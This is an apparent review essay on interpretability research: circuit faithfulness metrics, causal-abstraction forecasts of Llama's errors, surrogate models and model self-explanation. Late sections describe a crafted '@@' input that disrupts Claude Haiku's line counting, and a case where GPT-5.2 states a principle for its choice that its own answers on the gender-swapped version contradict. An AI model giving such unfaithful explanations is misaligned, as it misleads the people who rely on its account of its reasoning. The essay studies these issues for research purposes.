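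The attention patterns support this account. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". The imbalance starts in a duplicate-token head and passes through two induction heads. Two other S-inhibition heads mostly attend to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly.

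The circuit had the same built-in advantage when it scored 87 percent. In the original sentences the second "John" is the only repeated name, so a circuit that detects which name is repeated gives the same output as one in which the experimenter has marked the right position, and the score cannot distinguish them. The duplicate-token heads also attend to earlier copies of a word in random text, which is separate evidence that they detect repetition. But the faithfulness score could not show that this ability was enough to choose between two repeated names.

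### Changing the ablation changes the score

The score also depends on how it is measured, even on the original sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by varying the measurement while keeping the circuit fixed. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections, which is closer to their claim, gave a median score well over 100 percent. Taking replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered the score, as did ignoring word positions. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

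The circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores with the second, and some single sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

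Miller and colleagues found this spread concerning, because a circuit can match the model on average and still be wrong about many sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider it largely benign. They show that extreme scores tend to occur where the model's own effect is small, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, as in the second sentence above. This is a convincing explanation of the most extreme scores, but it is less reassuring about ordinary sentences, because the middle half of the scores in Miller's data also spanned up to 50 percentage points.

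Some of the variation arises because different ablation methods test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation leaves that information in place. To pass a test that uses zero ablation, a circuit must therefore include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, whereas under mean ablation it only needs to choose the name. As Miller and colleagues put it, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, therefore computes scores for several ablation methods, and separately tests whether a circuit found on one task still works on a related one.

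### Certified scores

Researchers often check a score while an experiment is running and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives one interval for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher must first declare which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and use a score between 0 and 1. The true value is the average score over those inputs and interventions.

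In the simplest version, the interval after n tests extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on each side of the average, where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) and δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this distance is 0.07. A second version uses the low variation among the scores to reduce it to about 0.005. Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the declared population.

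Asiaee applied this to the name-completion task. Each test runs the model on a corrupted sentence, restores the activations that certain heads had on the original sentence, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns. A 13-head circuit recovered 0.972 of the difference on average, and it took 357 tests to certify that the true average is at least 0.95.

The three name-mover heads alone recovered 0.964. This is unsurprising because their activations on the original sentence already contain the answer, and copying them over doesn't require the earlier steps. The test therefore gives almost the same score to the whole account and to its last step. Random sets of heads would be another useful comparison. Asiaee also caps each score at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model, as the one with S2 hacking does, would get a perfect score.

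The certificate applies only to the declared population. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, one compressed version agreed with the original 98.4 percent of the time when the tests swapped each of its units with probability 0.1, and 55.9 percent when the probability was 0.5. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate and cannot guarantee that the chosen score captures the mechanism. A certificate for the original sentences would have stayed valid after Nainani's experiments, because it made no claim about the altered prompts.

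### Does the circuit carry over?

Wang and colleagues built and tested the circuit on 15 templates that share one structure, with the two names in either order, and wrote that sentences with two repeated names were beyond their analysis. Nainani's result refutes the three-step algorithm as a general account of how GPT-2 small picks a name, but nobody had claimed that the isolated circuit would match the model on such sentences.

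Much of the circuit also carried over to the altered prompts. When Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit on these prompts with the original method, they found the same 26 heads. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" to the original 110 brought the circuit's logit difference down to 1.621, against the model's 2.118. With three mentions of "Mary", 20 extra connections gave 0.974 against 1.227. Faithfulness was 0.765 and 0.778, somewhat lower than on the original sentences but no longer above 1. The paper reports that the new circuits share 92 and 85 percent of their connections with the original, but this follows from adding 10 or 20 connections to the original 110. The reuse of the heads is stronger evidence that the circuit carried over, because the search could have found different ones.

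Newer work gives less support to the idea that each task has one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of the name task, for example with three people instead of two. They automatically extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on others. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of circuits transferred in only one direction, and one pair transferred in neither. Wu and colleagues also found that different templates of this task activate different circuits. Since nobody can list every template, they doubt that researchers can reliably predict what changing a circuit will do on a new template.

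The findings of complete head reuse and poor transfer may both be right, because the studies compare different things. Nainani's search identified the important heads, while Rai's circuits consist of the top 5 percent of connections. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that this choice can change the result in networks trained on simple logical proofs. Two networks shared many heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important ones, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. They shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

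A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from a mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one extracted from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the method had combined two mechanisms, and the score didn't reveal this.

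### What the explanation would have had to state

The altered prompts could test the explanation only if it had a rule for two repeated names. If "Mary" and "John" were suppressed equally, the logit difference would be near zero. The measured difference was 2.118, so "John" is suppressed more, and the original account doesn't explain why. Nainani and colleagues later found part of the reason. The model does better when the correct name comes first in the sentence, and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. Someone could now use this to forecast the logit difference on new sentences before running the model on them, then score the forecast.

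The explanation would also have needed to specify the ablation method and the score in advance, and to state that the isolated circuit's confidence in "Mary" should fall whenever the model's does. S2 hacking would then have counted as a failed prediction instead of a surprising success. Researchers have since used the same task to forecast a larger model's errors. Those forecasts are about the model's own answers, so an isolated circuit can't inflate the score by outperforming the model.

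The baseline of avoiding the last-mentioned name gives the right answer for every kind of prompt in the table without any knowledge of the heads, so getting "Mary" right on these prompts is no evidence for the circuit. A prompt like "John was late. When John met Mary, a friend gave a drink to" distinguishes the circuit from the baseline, because the circuit's rule of removing repeated names gives "Mary" and the baseline gives "John".

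*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) comes closer to stating where its explanation applies. It describes a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and tests it on altered sentences and on subjects and verbs held out from the original analysis. On most of the alterations, the circuit's sufficiency score stayed between 81 and 88 percent, compared with 83 percent on the original template. The paper identifies the exception as sentences with an adverb just before the verb, which researchers can use to decide beforehand whether to trust the circuit on a new sentence.

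## Predicting when a language model will be wrong on unfamiliar prompts

The name-completion circuit explains how a language model gets an answer right, and this kind of explanation might also predict wrong answers. If a researcher knows which internal quantity a model computes when it succeeds, she can check whether that quantity is present on an unfamiliar prompt and expect an error if it is absent. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their method uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a small, simple model correctly describes what a large network does.

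### Swapping one variable between two prompts

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare studying a neural network with studying the weather or an economy, where a very large number of small variables interact. A useful description has far fewer variables. The researcher writes a causal model that lists a few variables and how each depends on the others. The model describes the network well if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

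A prompt might ask whether an item costs between $5 and $9, and give the price as $3. A natural causal model for this price-tag task has two intermediate variables. L is true if the price is above the lower bound, U is true if it is below the upper bound, and the answer is "yes" if both are true. To test whether a network computes L, a researcher runs it on two prompts and copies the activations thought to hold L from one run (the source) into the other (the base). This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the causal model predicts what the answer should become.

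| Run | Bounds | Price | L | U | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | $5 to $9 | $3 | false | true | no |
| Source | $2 to $6 | $8 | true | false | no |
| Base with L from the source | $5 to $9 | $3 | true | true | yes |

The correct answer to both original prompts is "no", so copying the source's answer could not produce a "yes". If the network switches to "yes", this is good evidence that the copied activations carry L separately from U.

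Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. If the two agree on 930 of 1,000 random pairs of prompts, the accuracy is 0.93.

The researcher still has to find the activations that hold L. A network rarely stores a variable in one unit, and more often spreads it over many units as a direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (2, 1) on the base prompt and (1, 3) on the source, and L lies along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The component along u is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2 in the base and 0.6·1 + 0.8·3 = 3 in the source. The swap adds (3 − 2)u = (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation, which gives (2.6, 1.8). The component at right angles to u doesn't change.

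Distributed alignment search learns the direction, or a set of directions called a subspace. It makes a swap, compares the network's answer with the one the causal model predicts, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of prompts that the network had answered correctly, and also searched for the best layer, position in the prompt and number of directions.

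In the price-tag task, they found L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12. They also noticed a possible shortcut, in which the network answers "no" when L is false, without checking U. The swap in the table would still work, because it changes L before the network reaches U. Copying U from a prompt where L is false might fail, because the network may never have computed U there.

### Five tasks, each changed in two ways

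Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways that left the right answer to the task well defined but made Llama less accurate:

- in the price-tag task, they used another currency symbol or added typos;
- in name completion, they wrote the names in Chinese characters or turned the sentence into a short story with a question;
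- in a task about which country a city is in, they changed the language of the template or took all the examples in the prompt from one country;
- in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they relabeled the options or added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A";
- in a task where Llama has instructions not to reveal anything about Harry Potter, they asked it to identify longer passages from the books or reworded the question.

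These prompts are out of distribution relative to those used to find the variables, but they may well resemble something in Llama's training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Accuracy fell by between 1 percentage point (97% to 96%) and 27 points (98% to 71%).

A poster by Huang and colleagues gives an example from MMLU. Asked for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, Llama correctly chose 4 (option B). With the same options labeled Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta, it chose 6 (Delta).

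The task is to predict whether Llama's answer to a prompt is correct. Half the answers in each test set are correct. The forecaster sees the prompt, the answer and the activations, but has correctness labels only for familiar prompts. Unlike the forecasts about parenthesis networks, most of these are made after the model has produced its output, and the forecaster doesn't know the right answer.

### How to forecast an error

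The simplest baseline is Llama's confidence, meaning the average log-probability it gave to the words of its answer. Another is a linear probe trained on activations from familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues usually read these activations at the last word of the prompt, a common choice that requires no knowledge of how the model solves the task. They also tried a probe on the background, which is the part of the activations outside the subspace that holds the variable.

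Their own main method is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose an unusually worded prompt asks which country Kyoto is in, and Llama answers "Japan". The method works as follows:

1. Record the activations in the subspace that holds the country.
2. Copy them into Llama's run on a familiar prompt about another city, such as Lyon.
3. Check whether Llama now answers "Japan" instead of "France".
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts, and use the share of "Japan" answers as the forecast that the original answer was correct.

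If the share is low, "Japan" probably did not come from the usual country variable, and Huang and colleagues take that as a sign that the answer is wrong. They assume that a reliably accurate model has a systematic solution and makes errors when it departs from that solution.

The method cannot detect a wrong value that the model processes in the usual way. If Llama had learned that Kyoto is in China, it would answer "China", the copied activations would also produce "China", and the method would make a wrong forecast with high confidence.

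Another method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's certainty to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It takes less compute because it requires no repeated swaps, and it needs no examples of wrong answers.

The causal model completely solves name completion and price tags, so a few lines of code could compute the right answer and compare it with Llama's. No such program exists for exam questions. Huang and colleagues had no reason to include this perfect baseline, but its existence means that the results on name completion and price tags only test the idea, and nobody would need those forecasts in practice.

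### Results

The table shows AUROCs on the changed prompts. In each row, the second column gives the score of the best earlier method, including several versions of the confidence score. This favors the earlier methods because a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

| Change | Best earlier method | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price tag: currency | 0.631 (confidence) | 0.856 | 0.777 |
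| Price tag: typos | 0.840 (probe) | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Names: Chinese characters | 0.767 (confidence) | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Names: story and question | 0.749 (probe) | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| Cities: template language | 0.908 (confidence) | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Cities: one-country examples | 0.858 (probe) | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU: option labels | 0.784 (probe) | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| MMLU: extra option | 0.770 (confidence) | 0.810 | 0.774 |
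| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 (confidence) | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.739 (confidence) | 0.772 | 0.649 |
| Average | 0.798 | 0.862 | 0.745 |

Counterfactual simulation had the best score on eight of the ten changes. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 percent over earlier baselines, which is a difference in AUROC points, not a relative gain. It matches the gap between the simulation's average of 0.862 and the 0.723 of the best single earlier method, a confidence score. The gap would be about 0.06 against a forecaster who always picked the best earlier method for each change.

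Some of the eight wins are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. With typos, for example, value probing trailed the simulation by only 0.005, while the simulation's score varied by about 0.05. The clearest wins are on the currency change and the Chinese names.

Part of the advantage comes from knowing which activations hold the variable. When Huang and colleagues trained the ordinary probe on those activations, its average rose from 0.714 to 0.781. All of this gain came from the price, name and city tasks, because in the other two the variable is at the last word of the prompt anyway. The swaps raised the average by a further 0.08.

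The probe at the last word also shows why familiar prompts are a poor test. It averaged 0.883 on them, close to the simulation's 0.904, but on the changed prompts it fell to 0.714 while the simulation fell only to 0.862. Confidence also became unreliable on changed prompts. When the examples in the city prompts were all from Vietnam, Llama's accuracy hardly changed, and the best overall confidence score had an AUROC of 0.903. When they were all from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent and the AUROC fell to 0.693. The simulation scored 0.932 with the Vietnamese examples and 0.931 with the Surinamese ones.

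Simulation also lost to plain confidence on familiar prompts from MMLU, scoring 0.785 against 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete causal model. MMLU mixes subjects such as abstract algebra and international law, and its questions share only a multiple-choice structure. The variable records which option Llama picked. If Llama lacks the relevant legal knowledge, it can pick the wrong option and then output it in the normal way, an error the simulation cannot detect.

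The method also takes a lot of computation, because it runs Llama again for every familiar prompt used in the swaps. Huang and colleagues left out the 70-billion-weight version of Llama for lack of computing power. They tested all ten changes on the 8-billion-weight model, so nobody knows whether the advantage would hold for larger ones.

A researcher also has to write the causal model by hand, because general-purpose interpretability tools don't supply one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that the tools' outputs almost never contain causal claims, which may be why the tools did not help AI agents predict the effects of edited prompts. An intermediate approach is to extract the causal structure automatically. *Inside-Out*, a 2026 paper on image models, derives two measures from automatically discovered circuits, one for choosing a model before deployment and one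 for monitoring it afterwards, when no correct labels are available.

### Why a perfect swap score stops helping

Huang and colleagues found that, in the name and city tasks, subspaces that did better on swaps also predicted errors better, but gains in interchange accuracy stopped improving the forecasts once it was close to 1. Some subspaces in early layers had nearly perfect interchange accuracy but predicted errors poorly.

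This is probably because the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. In the price-tag task, an early layer might hold the price itself. Replacing $3 with $8 in that layer would change the answer as the causal model predicts, so interchange accuracy would be high. But if Llama always reads "$3" correctly and only makes mistakes later, in the comparison, then checking the price cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.5.

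Interchange accuracy also cannot show this problem by itself, because it measures whether the variable affects the answer using only pairs of prompts that Llama answered correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two subspaces have similar interchange accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts errors.

### Can the search find something the network doesn't use?

Alignment search adjusts a subspace until swapping activations within it has the desired effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) warns that the search can succeed with a subspace that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

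Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, d and e. The number d is 1 when L is true and 0 when L is false, but no later part of the network uses it. The number e is 0 on every real input, but later parts would change the answer if it were not 0. The network computes its answer elsewhere. Swapping along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), from a source with activation (1, 0) into a base with activation (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). Because e is no longer 0, the answer changes. This happens exactly when L differs between the two prompts. The swap therefore gives the predicted result, even though the network never uses d and e never varies on real inputs.

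Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and show that it also occurs with subspaces of several dimensions, including in the name-completion task. In the example, swapping the whole activation exposes the illusion, because it turns (0, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves e at 0 and the answer unchanged. If swapping part of an activation changes the answer but swapping all of it doesn't, the partial swap has probably put the network into a state that it doesn't normally enter.

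The error forecasts partly address this objection. Nobody trained the subspaces to recognize Llama's mistakes on Chinese names, so an AUROC of 0.997 there is evidence that they contain something relevant, but not proof that Llama uses them. In the example, d and the real computation depend on the same earlier step, so both could go wrong on the same unfamiliar prompts, and d would then forecast errors well without causing any. Kaufmann and colleagues had already shown with parenthesis classifiers that purely observational tools can predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

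Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Alignment search looks for variables along straight directions, but causal abstraction also allows more flexible maps between activations and variables. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily powerful, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so we would learn nothing about the network from a match.

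Roughly, this is possible because the map can do the computation itself. An early layer may contain the two bounds and the price but not the results of comparing them. A sufficiently powerful map could compare them, read off L and U, swap L, and translate the result into the activation for some other prompt with the required answer. The swaps would then work perfectly even if the network never computed L.

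Forecasting errors doesn't solve this problem. A map that solves the price-tag task by itself would detect Llama's mistakes very well, as would a few lines of code that compute the right answer, but it would reveal nothing about how Llama works. One could limit the map, but Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy, and conclude that researchers need to make assumptions about how models encode information.

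Huang and colleagues use the linear version and acknowledge that the representations in language models are neither fully linear nor fully non-linear. They treat how far linear methods generalize as an empirical question. This is reasonable for forecasting, where a method can be judged by its results. It is less adequate for defending the claim that Llama implements a particular causal model, because the evidence for that claim depends on the restriction to linear methods, which nobody has independently justified.

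### Building an input that should mislead the model

Researchers can use an explanation of a model to design a prompt that the model should get wrong, instead of forecasting which prompts it gets wrong. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

One study examined how Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by integers, so its input does not directly give the length of a line. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding "aluminum" would make it 51, so Haiku should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

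Gurnee and colleagues explain the behavior as follows:

1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They use the previous line break as a starting point, multiply the number of tokens by about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
2. Other heads estimate the width of the earlier lines, and Haiku stores it at the line breaks.
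3. So-called boundary heads compare the two estimates. Each responds most strongly when a particular number of characters is left.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and raise the probability of a line break if the word doesn't fit.

From finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted that there had to be others, tuned to different distances from the end of the line, and then found them.

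Haiku's character count is a useful example in the debate about linear maps. The counts lie on a twisting curve in a space of about six dimensions, not along a single direction, yet a linear probe predicts them almost perfectly (R² of 0.985). When Gurnee and colleagues swapped in the average activation for a different count within these six dimensions, Haiku's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Ablating the subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they ablated random subspaces of the same size.

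They then looked for a way to disrupt the counting. On a wider range of text, they found that heads which normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to the string `@@` instead. This happens in git diffs (listings of changes to source code), where `@@` is a delimiter and it makes sense to start counting after it. So they predicted that inserting `@@` in ordinary prose, where it means nothing, would draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the count.

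Inserting `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line disrupted Haiku's prediction of a new line, as expected. The heads attended to `@@` as well as to the line break.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would disrupt the model's prediction of a line break, the researchers also inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Before any insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most of the strings lowered it moderately and left the line break as the most likely next token. Whether a string repeated one character made no clear difference. A few strings disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these looked like code or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `@@`. The counting heads also attended to many of the most disruptive strings.

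The control makes the prediction more impressive, since a string picked at random from the 180 would probably have failed. But a fairer baseline is a person who knows nothing about the heads and guesses that code symbols will confuse a model reading prose. That person might well have tried `||`, `}}` or `@@`. The explanation adds the reason, which is that these strings pull attention away from the start of the line.

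Gurnee and colleagues also tested this reason more directly by asking Haiku to compare the lengths of two lines. Inserting `@@` into one line changed which one Haiku chose as the shorter, regardless of the order of the options. But when the text after the `@@` was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line as the shorter. This fits the idea that Haiku counts from the `@@` instead of from the beginning of the line. General confusion from strange symbols would not explain why the length of the text after them matters.

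The account predicted that the probability of a line break would fall, but not by how much, and it did not predict which other strings would be disruptive. The link between attention and disruption across the 180 strings is also a correlation. A causal test would insert `@@` but stop the counting heads from attending to it, then check whether the line break returns. Outside researchers cannot run this test on Haiku, whose weights are not public, but they may be able to run it on other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features in open models that also track the position in a line, each responding most strongly around a particular position.

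## Surrogate models and where they part from the original

A forecaster can predict a network's answers without working out its circuit by building a surrogate that gives the same answers on familiar inputs and running that instead. Interpretability researchers often do something similar when they simplify a network's activations before studying them, because they then understand the simplified version, not the original. Either way, the forecasts depend on how well the copy matches the original on inputs not used to build it.

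### Simplified copies of small Transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how well surrogates match the original for small Transformers that complete strings with 20 types of bracket. After `([]`, for example, the right closing bracket is `)`. Brackets in the training strings nest at most 10 levels deep. The score counts only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

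Each network has two layers with one attention head each. The first layer roughly computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the bracket that needs closing. To do this, the second head compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (a key), and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. Friedman and colleagues made three kinds of copy, each of which simplifies only this second head:

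- In the low-dimensional copy, they kept the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training strings, and dropped the rest of the 32 dimensions.
- In the clustered copy, they replaced each key and query with the center of a group of similar ones from the same strings.
- In the one-hot copy, they gave all the attention to the position with the highest weight, a change that doesn't depend on any data.

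| Test strings | Original network | Low-dimensional copy | One-hot copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar bracket patterns | perfect | agrees almost 100% of the time | agrees |
| New bracket patterns | almost perfect | clearly worse than the original | agrees |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% correct | somewhat worse than the original | slightly better than the original |

Four dimensions were enough for the near-perfect agreement in the first row. The clustered copy also matched the original better on familiar patterns than on new ones.

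The low-dimensional copy fails because the network also needs directions with less variation. One prominent direction marks whether the depth is odd or even. Finer differences in depth take up less of the variation, so the copy tends to lose them and can then confuse a bracket at depth 3 with one at depth 5. This rarely matters on familiar strings, but at depths 11 and 12, which never occur in training, the original often still finds the right bracket and the copy does not.

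Someone relying on the low-dimensional copy would therefore expect the network to fail on strings that it handles well, while someone relying on the one-hot copy would expect it to handle deep nesting slightly better than it does.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions, then made copies, each with one attention head simplified. The copies agreed with the originals more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that helps to repeat a word from earlier in the function. For characters in repeated words that the original predicted correctly, the copy agreed with it 75 percent of the time in Java but as little as 61 percent in an unfamiliar language. They found no visible gap on Java functions with deeper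 nesting, perhaps because human-written code has other clues about which bracket comes next.

Fitting the surrogate to unfamiliar data as well might narrow the gaps, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for generalization while accounting for little of the variation. A method that keeps only the directions with the most variation could therefore still drop that feature.

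### Training one model to predict another

A surrogate can also be a separate model that learns from examples of the original's behavior. Hubinger's remark that he could train another similar model and see what it does assumes that such a model would predict the original well. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with large language models, and compared the second model's predictions of the original with the original's predictions of itself.

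Binder and colleagues asked about a property of the answer a model would give. For instance, the prompt might ask for the next number after 1, 4 and 6, and the question is whether the model would give an even or an odd number. If the question asked for the answer itself, the model could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) one model on about 30,000 such questions about itself, and a second model on the same number of questions about the first. They then tested both on six datasets that neither had seen in this training, without letting them write out any reasoning.

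Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. More data did not close the gap: when Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000, at 35.2 percent. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

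Training GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another company's model, with no new forecasting questions, also changed its behavior. On prompts where its answers changed, its forecasts matched the new answers 35.4 percent of the time and the old ones 21.7 percent. A forecaster that had only memorized facts about the old behavior would not have adjusted.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its own answer internally and then computes the property it was asked about. This would explain why self-prediction failed on long outputs. The models did no better than always giving the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Forecasts about long outputs would save computation, but the forecasts that succeeded save little, because a one-word answer takes about as much work to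 produce as to forecast.

Self-prediction also had no advantage in the more practical task of predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent.

Most later work has found that models have little or no advantage in predicting their own behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that attributes the advantage to similarity, since models are better at predicting models more like themselves, and a model is most like itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to forecast whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behavior, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. In both cases, the other model's forecasts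 were as good as the model's own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and reports that a forecaster's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting its own behavior.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own measured behavior and made forecasts that correlated with the results at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record and reached 0.28. Neither correlation is strong, but the useful information was evidently in the record, where another model could use it too.

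If similarity to the original determines how well a surrogate predicts its behavior, the best surrogate is a closely related model, and an unrelated model may predict poorly even if it is more capable. But a closely related model is also the least informative about why the original behaves as it does, since it is likely to share the original's quirks without explaining them.

### Do a model's explanations help an observer?

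An observer can use a chatbot's explanation of one answer to predict its other answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how well such predictions work, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. An observer would infer that the model will also say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though both answers are right.

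Chen and colleagues score an explanation's precision, meaning how often the observer's inferences match the model's actual answers, and its generality, meaning the variety of questions it applies to. Questions on which the explanation gives no guidance don't count. The method is harder to apply to open-ended outputs because, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, an explanation can at best narrow down the possible summaries of an article, for example to those that mention the opening ceremony.

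High precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the observer might have guessed the same answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had each observer make two forecasts, one without the explanation and one with it. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

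If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of which asked for a yes-or-no judgment about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five models, including some of the 18, served as observers. Seeing a model's explanations improved the observers' predictions of its answers for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations carry some information that other models lack, which is hard to reconcile with the equal forecasts that Karvonen and colleagues found. However,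 Mayne and colleagues measured how useful a written explanation is to others, while Karvonen and colleagues measured a trained yes-or-no forecast.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong forecast. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, on principle, it does not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that staying on course would kill the four women, it swerved.

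Karvonen and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, a strong language model that reads the whole conversation before forecasting the effect of an edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function with parameters named `max` and `min` in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.81 on such edits. The researchers also trained models to write explanations of their own behavior. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

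*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test in this line and shows how well an observer can predict a model's outputs without any explanation. The observer, a language model, had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong. Given only the task description and the class names, the observer scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the correct class would score 0.5, so the observer must also have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets. The two models may tend to make mistakes on the same texts, or some of the official labels may be doubtful.

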